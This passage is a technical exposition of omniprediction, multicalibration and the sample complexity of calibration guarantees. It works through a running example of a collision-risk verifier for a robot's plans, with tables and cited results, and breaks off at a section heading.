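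An example shows why the argument works at any limit. Suppose 2,000 plans have a predicted collision probability of 2%, and 40 of them would collide if approved. Each refusal has a loss of 1 and each collision a loss of 100. A benchmark rule refuses half of the plans. Under multicalibration, it also refuses half of the 40 that would collide, so its loss is 1,000 + 20 × 100 = 3,000. Refusing every plan has a loss of 2,000. If the loss per refusal later rises to 3, the rule's loss is 5,000, while approving every plan has a loss of 4,000. The rule does no better than tossing a coin for each plan, so its loss is always halfway between the loss from refusing every plan and the loss from approving every plan.

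The family of tests has to include the decision rules themselves. A counterexample from the same paper uses three yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally likely. The event happens exactly when an even number of features are present. No weighted sum of the features is correlated with the event, so a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly multicalibrated for all weighted sums. Any decision based on that forecast is wrong half the time, but the rule "predict the event if at least two features are present" is wrong only a quarter of the time. Approval rules often compare a score with a cut-off, and an engineer who tests only the scores can miss such a rule.

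### Real and simulated outcomes

A later proof is more direct and covers more losses. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022) gave it in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a family of tests if every test has nearly the same average on real outcomes as on outcomes drawn at random from the predictions. On the simulated outcomes the predictions are exactly right, so the best response beats every benchmark rule. Two conditions carry this result over to the real outcomes:

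- **Decision OI:** the best response has nearly the same average loss on real and simulated outcomes.
- **Hypothesis OI:** each benchmark rule has nearly the same average loss on real and simulated outcomes.

If both hold to within ε, then for every rule c

real loss of best response ≤ its simulated loss + ε ≤ simulated loss of c + ε ≤ real loss of c + 2ε.

Decision OI is the matched form of decision calibration that Derr and colleagues prefer. Alone, it therefore does not rule out the model that assigns a 5% collision probability to plans that never collide. Hypothesis OI does rule it out if "approve everything" is a benchmark rule, because that rule has a simulated loss of 5 per plan and a real loss of 0.

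For the robot, a collision adds 100 to the loss from approving a plan and nothing to the loss from refusing it. Decision OI therefore requires the predicted and observed numbers of collisions to match among the plans that the verifier approves. Hypothesis OI requires them to match among the plans that each benchmark rule would approve. This second condition is a case of multiaccuracy, which requires prediction errors to average to zero on each group, without conditioning on the prediction. A new limit doesn't change which plans the benchmark rules would approve, but it does change which plans the verifier approves, so decision OI has to hold for every limit that might apply.

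Multiaccuracy is weak by itself. In *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe two equally common cases that each have a 50% chance of the event. A predictor that gives one case 0% and the other 100% is right on average over the whole population but wrong about both cases. Calibration excludes this predictor. Calibrated multiaccuracy requires both conditions and is weaker than multicalibration. If the benchmark rules give yes-or-no verdicts, calibrated multiaccuracy is enough for omniprediction with any bounded loss, convex or not. The known algorithms for it are also much more efficient than those for multicalibration.

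### An omnipredictor that understates the risk

Multicalibration is therefore sufficient but not necessary for omniprediction with convex losses. It is equivalent to a stronger property, swap omniprediction, which requires the predictor to compete even with someone who picks a different benchmark rule for each predicted value. Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025) study this property in *Improved Bounds for Swap Multicalibration and Swap Omniprediction*.

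In October 2026, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues proved in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that an ordinary omnipredictor's average prediction doesn't even have to match the overall frequency of the event. For example, suppose the robot's plans are 90% clear and 10% crowded, and the benchmark class contains only "approve everything" and "refuse everything". Suppose also that a model predicts a 0.1% chance of collision for clear plans, which is correct, and 0.59% for crowded plans, which really collide 5% of the time.

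The verifier refuses every plan at limits below 0.1% and approves every plan at limits above 0.59%. In each case that is the better of the two benchmark rules. Between those limits it approves only the clear plans, which does better than both rules. The model is therefore an omnipredictor with zero error for every limit, even though it predicts about 15 collisions over 10,000 plans and 59 happen.

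Casacuberta and colleagues' proof follows the same pattern. They start with an omnipredictor, here the constant forecast of 0.59%, and show that moving any of its predictions towards the true probability preserves the guarantee. They then correct only the errors in one direction, so the remaining errors are all in the other direction and no longer cancel. For benchmark classes in which every rule is nearly uncorrelated with some pattern of outcomes, they construct omnipredictors whose average prediction is off by at least 25 percentage points.

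A verifier requires more if it also needs to know its losses in advance. Loss OI is the condition that the difference in loss between the best response and each benchmark rule is nearly the same on real and simulated outcomes. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that if the benchmark class includes a neutral action, whose loss doesn't depend on the outcome, loss OI implies both decision OI and hypothesis OI, and therefore a form of calibrated multiaccuracy. Refusal is neutral for the robot because the rule "refuse everything" has a loss of 1 on both real and simulated outcomes. Any mismatch in the comparison with that rule must therefore come from the best response. Ruling out that mismatch gives decision OI, and comparing the best response with the other rules then gives hypothesis OI. The understating model fails at a 1% limit, where it predicts a loss of 0.149 per plan and the real loss is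 0.59.

### Proper calibration

Even for loss OI, the calibration half can be weaker than the usual definition. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) identifies the condition it needs, called proper calibration. A loss is proper if reporting the true probability is the best strategy. The paper shows that, for decision OI, any loss combined with its best response behaves like a proper loss, and that thresholds are enough to test all proper losses. In the robot's case, the predicted and observed numbers of collisions must match for every cut-off, both among the plans below it and among those above it.

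If the match must be exact, this is the same as ordinary calibration, which agrees with Derr and colleagues' equivalence for yes-or-no events. The two add up small errors differently. Suppose a model uses ten predicted values, 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 1%, with 1,000 plans at each. It predicts 1, 2, 3 and 4 collisions at the lowest four values, but 2, 1, 4 and 3 occur. The pattern continues, with one more collision than predicted at each odd step and one fewer at each even step.

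The expected calibration error adds up all ten misses, giving 10 per 10,000 plans, or 0.1 percentage points. But below any cut-off, the misses cancel in pairs, and the total is never off by more than one collision. So at every limit, the verifier's estimate of its average loss is within 100/10,000 = 0.01 of the truth. Okoroafor and colleagues prove that proper calibration, together with multiaccuracy on the tests derived from the losses and benchmark rules, gives omniprediction. Using proper calibration instead of the stricter expected calibration error also reduces the amount of data required.

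Their most data-efficient predictors are randomised, so the same plan can get a different prediction each time the verifier evaluates it. A planner could resubmit a refused plan until it passed. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) removes the randomness from the final predictor while needing almost no extra data. Fixing the random choices in advance is not enough to do this. For example, suppose one context never leads to the event and another always does. A predictor that chooses randomly between 1/3 and 2/3 in each context can be perfectly calibrated, but if each context keeps just one of those values, the expected calibration error is at least 1/6.

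### Promises to users with unknown utilities

A supplier might publish collision forecasts for many warehouses without knowing how each customer will use them. Two measures describe what the supplier can promise every customer whose payoffs lie in a fixed range.

The U-calibration error is the most that any such customer could have gained if the supplier had replaced all its forecasts with a single fixed one. In *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe the guarantee as low regret compared with following any static "base rate" prediction. This amounts to omniprediction with only fixed actions as benchmarks.

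Hu and Wu (2024) introduced the other measure, calibration decision loss, in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. For payoffs between 0 and 1, it is the most that any customer could have gained had the supplier replaced each forecast with the outcome frequency observed when that forecast was given. It also bounds every customer's swap regret, because replacing one action with another throughout is a coarser change than correcting each forecast separately.

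The understating model shows the difference between the two promises. It predicts a 0.1% chance of collision for each of 9,000 clear plans, of which 9 collide, and 0.59% for each of 1,000 crowded plans, of which 50 collide. One customer can only approve or refuse plans, with the original losses, and approves them all for a total loss of 5,900. Another customer can also run the robot at half speed, with a loss of 0.4 for the delay plus 20 if it collides. This customer's best response is full speed when the predicted chance of collision is below 0.5%, half speed between 0.5% and 3%, and refusal above 3%. It therefore runs the clear plans at full speed and the crowded ones at half speed, for a total loss of 900 + 400 + 1,000 = 2,300.

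| Change in hindsight | Gain with two actions | Gain with three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Take one fixed action on every plan | None | None |
| Replace each action with another | None | 400 |
| Correct each forecast | 4,000 | 400 |

The customer with three actions should have refused every plan that it ran at half speed. U-calibration doesn't detect this mistake, because taking any single action on all 10,000 plans would not have been better. The model's U-calibration error is zero. Frongillo and colleagues cite a theorem that the worst regret over all bounded proper losses is at most twice the worst regret over two-action losses like the verifier's, and this model has no regret on those two-action losses at any limit.

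For the customer with two actions, a guarantee on swap regret adds little to the guarantee on fixed actions, because replacing every approval with a refusal produces the fixed rule "refuse everything". A guarantee on calibration decision loss is stronger, because correcting the forecast for crowded plans from 0.59% to 5% would lead this customer to refuse them and save 4,000. But calibration decision loss is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model. Guaranteeing zero loss for every possible user therefore requires perfect calibration, which decision calibration for one known user does not.

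### A stricter limit at night

The verifier may also use facts about the plan that aren't in the prediction. Suppose a collision at night has a loss of 500 because nobody is there to help. The limit is then 0.2% at night and still 1% during the day.

| Time | Predicted probability | Plans | Collisions predicted | Collisions observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.1% | 8,000 | 8 | 2 |
| Day | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 26 |
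| Night | 0.1% | 2,000 | 2 | 8 |
| Night | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 14 |

This model is perfectly calibrated overall. It predicts 10 collisions among the plans it rates at 0.1% risk and 40 among those it rates at 2%, and both counts match the observed ones. It is also multiaccurate for day and night, with 22 collisions predicted and observed at night and 28 during the day. A single limit for all plans would cause no problem. At night, however, the verifier approves the 2,000 plans rated at 0.1%, expecting collisions to cause a loss of 1,000, but the actual loss is 4,000. Refusing those plans would have caused a loss of 2,000.

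The errors cancel between day and night at each predicted value, and between predicted values at night, but the night verifier's decision depends on both the hour and the prediction. It therefore needs predictions that are right on average among night plans below its limit and among those above it. This is enough if the night limit is fixed. If that limit may change too, the model must be calibrated within the night plans at every cut-off, which multicalibration over day and night provides.

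*Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) handles unknown losses and unknown groups together. A panpredictor is an omnipredictor within each group of a chosen family. For any loss and any group, the best response to its predictions does nearly as well on that group as the best benchmark rule for that loss and group. The tolerance for each group is ε divided by the square root of the group's share of all cases, so the guarantee is weaker for rarer groups. Night plans make up a quarter of the table, so their tolerance is 2ε, while a group with 1% of the plans has a tolerance of 10ε.

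Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that step calibration is enough for panprediction. Within each group, prediction errors must average to nearly zero over the cases where both the prediction and a benchmark rule's output are below chosen cut-offs. The proof derives decision OI and hypothesis OI separately for each group. But someone has to choose the family of groups before training. If it includes "night" but not "the shortcut that forklifts use", the panpredictor has no guarantee for the shortcut.

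### Weak benchmarks and violation rates

The guarantee is also only as strong as the benchmark class. If that class contains just the two fixed verdicts, the constant forecast of 0.59% is an omnipredictor for every limit, yet at a 1% limit it leads the verifier to approve every crowded plan. Adding the rule "refuse crowded plans" to the class rules out the constant forecast. To include that rule, the engineer has to either think of crowding beforehand or choose a class broad enough to contain it, and it is harder for a forecast to match the best rule in a broader class.

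A competitive loss doesn't by itself limit how often approved plans collide. If "refuse everything" is a benchmark rule and the verifier's loss is no higher than that rule's, at most 1% of its approved plans can collide, because otherwise refusing them would have given a lower loss. Allowing a tolerance ε weakens this limit. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the verifier approves only 100 of 10,000 plans, of which 6 collide. Its loss is 9,900 for the refusals plus 600 for the collisions, or 1.05 per plan. That is within the tolerance of the loss of 1 per plan for refusing everything, even though 6% of the approved plans collide.

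Even with no tolerance, minimising loss applies the risk limit that the loss function implies, which may differ from the one in the specification. If a regulator requires a collision rate below 0.1% but the loss function still implies a limit of 1%, a verifier that minimises loss will approve plans with a 0.5% risk. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (2022) extends omniprediction to tasks that have constraints as well as an objective, including constraints on particular groups. The decision maker solves the whole task as if the predictions were the true probabilities. A verifier could then refuse as few plans as possible while keeping the predicted collision rate below 0.1%. The real rate will stay below 0.1% only if predicted and observed collisions also match closely enough among the approved plans, which ordinary omniprediction doesn't require.

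These guarantees also assume that the verdicts don't affect which plans arrive or how they turn out, and most of the guarantees concern a single yes-or-no event. If the regulator decides that near misses count as violations, an omnipredictor for collisions doesn't help, however many limits it covers. The model would have to distinguish collisions, near misses and clean runs. Hu, Tian and Yang prove that omniprediction is possible with several outcomes, but the amount of data their method needs grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

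## Proofs about how much data each guarantee needs

A guarantee that covers fewer decisions should take less data, and theorems on sample complexity show how much less. The sample complexity of a guarantee is the number of cases from which some algorithm can learn a predictor with error at most ε, whatever distribution the cases come from. For the robot, a case is a plan and a record of whether it ended in a collision. The theorems give growth rates and leave out constant factors and, usually, logarithmic ones. Halving the error takes four times as many cases if the number of cases grows as ε^-2, and eight times as many if it grows as ε^-3.

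### One event, with and without groups

Calibrating a single probability to within error ε takes about ε^-2 cases, because always forecasting the base rate is calibrated, and estimating the base rate means estimating one average. Collina and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, proved that multicalibration requires about ε^-3 cases, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even if its predictions are partly random. Most earlier algorithms needed between ε^-4 and ε^-10 cases on the same measure.

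The extra data is needed only if the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, though very slow growth is enough. With a fixed number of groups g, an engineer can sort plans by which groups they belong to and estimate one average for each combination. There are at most 2^g combinations, so this takes about 2^g/ε² cases. Two groups require little data, but ten overlapping groups can form 1,024 combinations, and at ε = 0.01 the method then takes about 10 million cases, more than the general method needs.

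Noarov and Roth prove a result that shows where the extra factor of 1/ε comes from. It covers any finite set of N tests, each of which weights a case by a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the plan and its prediction. About (log N)/ε² cases are enough to learn a predictor whose weighted errors average to within ε of zero on every test. The dependence on N is logarithmic because the chance that a sample's estimate for one test is off by more than ε shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, so a little more data covers many more tests.

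Calibration is a family of such tests, but a huge one. If a model misses by +3, −2 and +1 collisions at three predicted values, the expected calibration error counts a total of 6, which is also what one gets by giving the three values the signs +, − and + and adding. Keeping the total small therefore means keeping the sum small for every possible pattern of signs. With predictions rounded to steps of ε, there are about 1/ε predicted values and 2^(1/ε) patterns. For N groups that makes N × 2^(1/ε) tests, and the logarithm of this number is roughly log N + 1/ε. The costs are then

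any N tests: log N / ε²,

multicalibration on N groups: (log N + 1/ε) / ε².

Let ε be 0.01 and N be 1,000, and ignore the constants. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so 1,000 tests need about 69,000 cases. Multicalibration on 1,000 groups needs (6.9 + 100) × 10,000, or about 1.07 million. Nearly all of those cases come from the sign patterns. Going from 1,000 groups to a million would add only about 69,000 more.

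The robot's verifier has one known limit, so it needs only two tests, which take about 7,000 cases. If the limit could be any of 100 known values, the verifier would need 200 tests and about 53,000 cases.

### Omniprediction at the price of one loss

An omnipredictor needs only multiaccuracy and proper calibration, so it doesn't have to pass every sign pattern. Proper calibration requires errors to cancel on each side of every cut-off. With predictions in steps of ε, there are only about 1/ε cut-offs, so they add log(1/ε) to the formula instead of the 1/ε that the sign patterns added. With 1,000 further tests derived from the losses and benchmark rules, an omnipredictor needs about 115,000 cases at ε = 0.01.

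This is close to the amount of data needed to minimise a single loss. Okoroafor and colleagues proved this bound for predictors with random outputs, and Noarov and Roth extended it to deterministic ones. An earlier bound, for omniprediction through full calibration and multiaccuracy, grew as ε^-10, which is 10^20 cases at ε = 0.01.

The low data requirement depends on a limited benchmark class. In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) consider a predictor that must compete with every possible rule. The guarantee is then equivalent to estimating the true probability of each case. If the true probability can be any smooth function of ten features, the average error shrinks no faster than n^(-1/12), where n is the number of cases. Reducing that error to 0.1 could take on the order of 10^12 cases.

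The tolerance matters too. An ε of 0.01 is a full percentage point, which is the robot's entire limit. The earlier calculation for the robot used ε = 0.0005 to keep the extra loss below 0.1 per plan. At that tolerance, the formulas give about 28 million cases for 1,000 tests and 8 billion for multicalibration on 1,000 groups. (These bounds don't use the fact that collisions are rare, which changes the arithmetic.)

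### Calibration plus multiaccuracy

Many proofs of omniprediction go through calibrated multiaccuracy. Gibbs and Tibshirani proved that this approach can't achieve the ε^-2 rate. Even with a single multiaccuracy test, the error of a deterministic predictor learned from n cases is at least a constant times n^(-2/5) in the worst case, so the number of cases needed for error ε grows at least as ε^(-5/2). They explain this as a conflict between calibration and multiaccuracy. Confirming that predictions of 0.5% are right takes many cases with that prediction, so the model should use few distinct values. But the predictions also have to vary enough to follow the multiaccuracy test.

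The exponent is 5/2 here and 3 for multicalibration because multicalibration forces the predictor to make finer distinctions. Suppose there are k equally common kinds of plan, whose collision probabilities rise in even steps, and each probability has a small hidden shift of about ε. Detecting the shift for one kind takes about 1/ε² cases of that kind, so detecting all the shifts takes about k/ε² cases in total.

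- Multicalibration on suitably chosen groups forces the average prediction error down to about ε. The predictor then has to separate about 1/ε kinds, which costs ε^-3.
- Calibration with one multiaccuracy test only forces the average *squared* error down to about ε, so a typical error can be as large as √ε. The predictor has to separate about 1/√ε kinds, which costs ε^(-5/2).

At ε = 0.01 that is 100 kinds against 10, with about 10,000 cases for each.

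*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, November 2026) extended the lower bound to random predictors and gave an algorithm that matches it. The algorithm learns fine-grained scores and rounds each one at random to a neighbouring value on a coarse grid, so that the average stays the same. If the neighbours are 0% and 1%, a score of 0.6% becomes 1% with probability 0.6 and 0% otherwise. Rounding to the nearest of m values can add a calibration error of about 1/m. Random rounding on a well-placed grid adds only about 1/m², because the errors at adjacent grid values largely cancel. Learning the scores adds an error of about √(m/n). Balancing this against 1/m gives an error of about n^(-1/3), the multicalibration rate, while balancing it against 1/m² gives about n^(-2/5).

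A deterministic predictor can't round this way, and Lu and colleagues proved that it needs more data in the worst case. Multicalibration has no such penalty. Before Noarov and Roth, the best deterministic method for multicalibration needed about ε^-6 cases, because recurring plans were hard to handle. If a plan is very rare, one can fix its random prediction in advance and the resulting errors average out, and if it is very common, one can estimate its collision rate directly. But at ε = 0.01, with the amount of data Noarov and Roth were aiming for, a plan that makes up between about one in a million and one in a hundred cases is too common for the first method and too rare for the second. They solved this by computing a confidence interval for each recurring plan and allowing random predictions only in or near that interval. The interval narrows as the plan becomes more common, so fixing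 the prediction afterwards does little harm.

The table gives the rates for a single event, omitting constants and some logarithmic factors. N is the number of groups or tests.

| Guarantee | Growth of the cost | Cases at ε = 0.01, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Any N tests | log N/ε² | 69,000 |
| Omniprediction | (log N + log(1/ε))/ε² | 115,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random predictions | log N/ε² + 1/ε^(5/2) | 169,000 |
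| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic predictions | log N/ε² + (log N)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3) | 479,000 |
| Multicalibration | (log N + 1/ε)/ε² | 1.07 million |

For one event, the broadest guarantee needs about 15 times as much data as a guarantee for an equal number of chosen tests. The saving from choosing tests is meaningful but not enormous, and it grows as ε shrinks.

### Predictions with many components

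The savings are much larger when the model predicts many things at once. Suppose the specification lists d violation events, such as collisions and dropped packages, and the model gives a probability for each. Most results for this case are about online prediction, where the forecaster makes a prediction in each round and then sees the outcome. The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses. If the total error after T rounds grows as √T, the average error shrinks as 1/√T, so reaching an average error of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds.

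*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) introduced a guarantee that engineers can fit to the decisions they care about. They list conditioning events that depend on the plan and the prediction, such as "the verifier approves" or "the verifier refuses a night plan". Over the rounds when an event occurs, every component of the predicted probabilities must match the observed frequency on average. If the events are a verifier's decision regions, this guarantee is the stronger form of decision calibration from the proofs for a fixed decision, and the verifier has low swap regret.

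As Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, restate the theorem, the bias on each of N conditioning events is at most about

√(log(dNT)/T),

where errors count as a share of all T rounds. Take 50 violation events, a million rounds and 1,000 verifiers that each approve or refuse. There are 2,000 conditioning events, and the bound is about 0.50 percentage points. With a million verifiers it is 0.57. The computing time per round grows faster, as a polynomial in the number of conditioning events.

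The guarantee is weaker for rare conditioning events. If one of the 2,000 events occurs in only 1% of the rounds, the same theorem bounds the average error within those 10,000 rounds by about 5 percentage points.

### Is full calibration exponential in the dimension?

One can treat full calibration of all d probabilities as a case of the same guarantee, with one conditioning event for each cell in a grid of possible predictions. With 50 components and steps of 0.1, the grid has about 10^50 cells. The natural logarithm of that number is only 115, so the bound for any single cell is still useful. But the calibration error is the sum of the errors over all cells, and this method can't bound that sum until there are more rounds than cells.

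For this reason, Noarov and colleagues write that the resources needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the dimension. In *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022) make a similar claim about multicalibration and conclude that it is infeasible in practice with more than a few classes. For online calibration of d events, the best bound was (1/ε)^O(d) rounds, where O(d) is some constant times d.

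*High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, October 2026) reduced this to d^O(1/ε). Its algorithm uses no grid. After each round, it stores a weighted average of the outcomes so far, with weights of 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on from newest to oldest. It then draws its next forecast at random from the stored averages, with the same weights favouring recent ones.

For a fixed tolerance ε, the number of rounds is now polynomial in d, so online calibration of d events need not take exponentially many rounds. But the power of d rises as ε shrinks. If the constants in the exponents are 1, then for 50 events and ε = 0.1 the bound falls from 10^50 rounds to 50^10, or about 10^17. At ε = 0.01 it rises from 10^100 to about 10^170. With these constants, the new bound is smaller only when d is larger than 1/ε.

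No algorithm can keep the number of rounds polynomial in both d and 1/ε. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) cites proofs that, once d is large enough compared with 1/ε, the number of rounds must grow exponentially in some power of 1/ε. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) uses a lower bound on swap regret to show that even d^O(log 1/ε) rounds are not enough.

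The result for d events also does not cover a world model's entire predicted distribution, which gives a probability to each combination of events. Fifty yes-or-no events have 2^50 combinations. Fishelson and Mohri prove the same bound for a single outcome with d possible values, but applying it to these combinations would make d equal to 2^50, so the bound would again be exponential in the number of events.

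The algorithm also doesn't use the plans. Its forecasts depend only on past outcomes, so it gives the same forecast for a clear floor and a crowded one. It proves that *some* forecaster can be calibrated in that many rounds, but not that a detailed world model can be calibrated without losing the information it contains.

### Recalibrating a model that already exists

Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error*, study that other task. They start with a given predictor for k classes and a sample of independent cases, and seek a recalibrated version whose squared error is barely higher. They sort predictions into bins and compute the miss for each bin and class, weighted by the bin's share of cases. A number p sets how the misses combine. When p = 1 they add up to the expected calibration error, and when p = ∞ only the largest one counts.

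For every p above 1, the number of cases their algorithm needs is polynomial in 1/ε and grows only logarithmically with k. With p = ∞ it needs about 1/ε² cases, because a bin that holds less than a fraction ε of the cases can't have a weighted miss above ε, and at most 1/ε bins hold more than that. With p = 2 it needs about 4/ε⁴, or 400 million cases at ε = 0.01. The number grows without limit as p approaches 1, and at p = 1.1 and ε = 0.01 the formula gives about 10^50 cases.

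The excluded value, p = 1, is the one that matters for decisions. Suppose a model spreads 10,000 plans evenly over 10,000 bins and is wrong by 50 percentage points in each. The largest weighted error is 0.005 percentage points, which is excellent for p = ∞, but the error for p = 1 is the sum, 50 points. If all the errors within the approved region have the same sign, the verifier's loss estimate could be badly wrong. Zhao and colleagues' recalibration avoids this problem by summing errors only over the few decision regions.

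When groups are added, the data needed for multicalibration from a sample again grows exponentially with the dimension. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) prove a rate of about ε^-(d+2) for d linked properties, such as a quantile together with the conditional value at risk that a risk-averse owner might use. Their lower and upper bounds both have this exponent, and they credit Collina and colleagues with the same rate for d averages. The proof resembles the one for a single event, except that the kinds of plan now form a d-dimensional grid with about (1/ε)^d points, and each point still takes about 1/ε² cases. At ε = 0.01, two properties need about 100 million cases and ten need about 10^24.

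### Serving decision makers one doesn't know

A supplier of forecasts can't list the decision regions of customers it doesn't know. This adds little to the data needed for U-calibration, which means that every customer has low regret compared with any fixed action. Luo et al. (2024), in *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond*, proved that with K possible outcomes, the smallest achievable total error after T rounds grows as √(KT). If the losses change only gradually with the forecast, the total error can grow as slowly as log T.

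A single forecaster can achieve both. *Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration* (2026) gives one whose expected regret is at most 4√(KT) for every bounded proper loss and grows only as log T for smooth ones. With three outcomes (collision, near miss and clean run) and a million plans, the first bound averages 0.007 per plan for losses between 0 and 1. On the robot's scale, where a collision is a loss of 100 and a refusal is a loss of 1, that is 0.7 per plan. The bound applies to each customer's expected regret separately, and the paper gives no bound for the worst-off customer in each run.

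Calibration decision loss gives a stronger guarantee, since it bounds every customer's swap regret. For a single yes-or-no event, Hu and Wu showed that its growth can also be held to √T, up to logarithmic factors. Expected calibration error must grow faster. Roth and Shi cite a proof that it grows at least as T^0.528, and Fishelson and Mohri report an algorithm that achieves about T^0.663. Bringing the average down to 0.01 therefore takes about 10,000 rounds for calibration decision loss and somewhere between 17,000 and 860,000 for expected calibration error. This difference comes entirely from how the two measures count small errors.

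Hu and Wu's bound doesn't depend on how many actions a customer has, but with several components the number of actions probably matters. Each decision region is an interval in one dimension but a polygon in two, and a customer with more actions can divide the space of predictions into more complicated pieces. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of about d√(kT) on total swap regret for every customer with at most k actions, where d is the number of components. The forecaster must know k in advance.

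They also give evidence, though not a proof, that k has to appear in the bound. They construct a customer with about as many actions as there are rounds, whose swap regret is small only if the forecasts are well calibrated. A good bound without k that held for all customers would therefore yield a much better calibration algorithm than anyone has found.

The next table compares how much data each guarantee needs for 50 violation events and an average error of 0.1. It sets the unknown constants to 1, so only the large differences are meaningful.

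| Guarantee | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Correct averages in the two decision regions of one known verifier | 1,200 |
| Low swap regret for every verifier with two actions | 8 million |
| Full calibration, Fishelson and Mohri's bound | 10^17 |
| Full calibration, grid methods | 10^50 |

For a planner that chooses among 1,000 routes, the second figure would be about 6 billion. The algorithm behind it is also impractical, because it considers every way a customer's decision regions could divide a grid of predictions. For two actions and 50 events, there are roughly T^5000 ways. Knowing the decisions in advance therefore saves far more computation than data. Rivkin and colleagues have a polynomial-time algorithm for cases with only one or two components.

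### From worst cases to a particular warehouse

A lower bound such as ε^-3 means that for every algorithm there is some distribution of cases that requires that much data. Collina and colleagues build their distribution from a staircase of probabilities with hidden shifts, and choose the groups to expose every mistake. Real plans may need much less data. If collisions depended only on whether the floor is clear or crowded, two averages would be enough, and no group of plans could make the task harder. A trained world model may also be nearly calibrated already, and the rate for learning from scratch would then be a poor guide to how much more data it needs.

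The upper bounds hold for every distribution, but only for the algorithms in the proofs. An engineer who trains a neural network on 1.07 million plans by standard methods isn't guaranteed a multicalibrated model. Some of the algorithms are too slow to run. For example, Lu, Noarov and Roth's deterministic method for calibrated multiaccuracy can take exponential time if implemented directly. The missing constants could also reverse the order of guarantees with similar rates, but they are very unlikely to reverse a gap as large as the one between 8 million and 10^17.

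Gibbs and Tibshirani compared several methods on simulated data and on a sales forecasting dataset. Boosting methods, which aim at calibration and related conditions, did worse than methods that aim at omniprediction directly, as the theory predicts. This is some evidence that the ordering holds beyond the constructed examples, but it is not evidence that the exponents do.

The bounds for learning from a sample also assume independent cases from the distribution the verifier will face. More data from the main corridor doesn't reduce the error on a shortcut the robot never used in training. Online bounds drop this assumption, but they require that the forecaster receives the outcome of every round. When the verifier refuses a plan, the robot doesn't run it, so there is no record of whether it would have ended in a collision.

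## What can be checked from data, and the cost of rare violations

An engineer who receives a finished world model has to use a set of records, each with a prediction and an outcome, to judge whether the model is calibrated. Whoever trained the model probably didn't use one of the algorithms that have proven guarantees.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, say that a measure of miscalibration should be testable, meaning that one can estimate it reliably from a finite sample, and actionable, meaning that a small value guarantees good decisions. With a testable measure, one can also train any model on half of the data, test it on the other half and, if it fails, use a constant forecast of the base rate instead. The resulting forecast is calibrated to within the chosen tolerance with high probability.

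Such a test doesn't show which of two models is more useful. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares two finished models by the largest advantage one has over the other across all decisions with suitably scaled payoffs. In one of its examples, a slightly miscalibrated rain forecast is at least as good for every decision as a perfectly calibrated one that always gives the base rate.

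### Why expected calibration error can't be estimated

Expected calibration error is actionable in the sense that, if losses lie between 0 and 1, reinterpreting the predictions can reduce the average loss of a yes-or-no decision by at most twice this error. But it isn't testable from data if the model gives nearly every plan a different prediction.

In two hypothetical warehouses, the model predicts a collision probability close to 0.5% for every plan. In the first, every plan has exactly the predicted probability. In the second, one plan in 200 always ends in a collision and the others never do, with no pattern to which plans collide. Each prediction appears only once in the records, with a single outcome, so records from the two warehouses look the same. The expected calibration error is zero in the first warehouse and 0.005 × 0.995 + 0.995 × 0.005, or about 1 percentage point, in the second.

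Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give a precise limit on how accurately the squared calibration error can be estimated. If the model's predictions cover an interval around a value c, every estimator is off by at least c(1 − c)/2 on average for some distribution, however many records it uses. The two warehouses show where this number comes from. The squared error is 0 in the first and about c(1 − c) in the second, so an estimator that can't tell them apart must be off by at least half the difference in one of them.

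Rounding the predictions to a few values makes it possible to estimate the calibration error, but the estimate then describes the rounded model. Rossellini and colleagues prove that when outcomes are uncertain enough, any procedure that guarantees a low expected calibration error for every distribution must usually return a model with a limited number of distinct predictions. This rules out the smooth outputs of logistic regression and most neural networks.

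Chatterjee and Barber propose a substitute, rankECE, that needs no bins. It sorts the records by prediction, multiplies each record's error by the next one's, and averages the products. Neighbouring records have nearly equal predictions, so if the model is miscalibrated in that range, their errors tend to have the same sign and their product tends to be positive. In expectation, this average never exceeds the true squared calibration error, so a clearly positive value is evidence of miscalibration. A low value is reassuring only if the miscalibration changes gradually with the prediction, which is not the case in the second warehouse.

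### From distance to cutoffs

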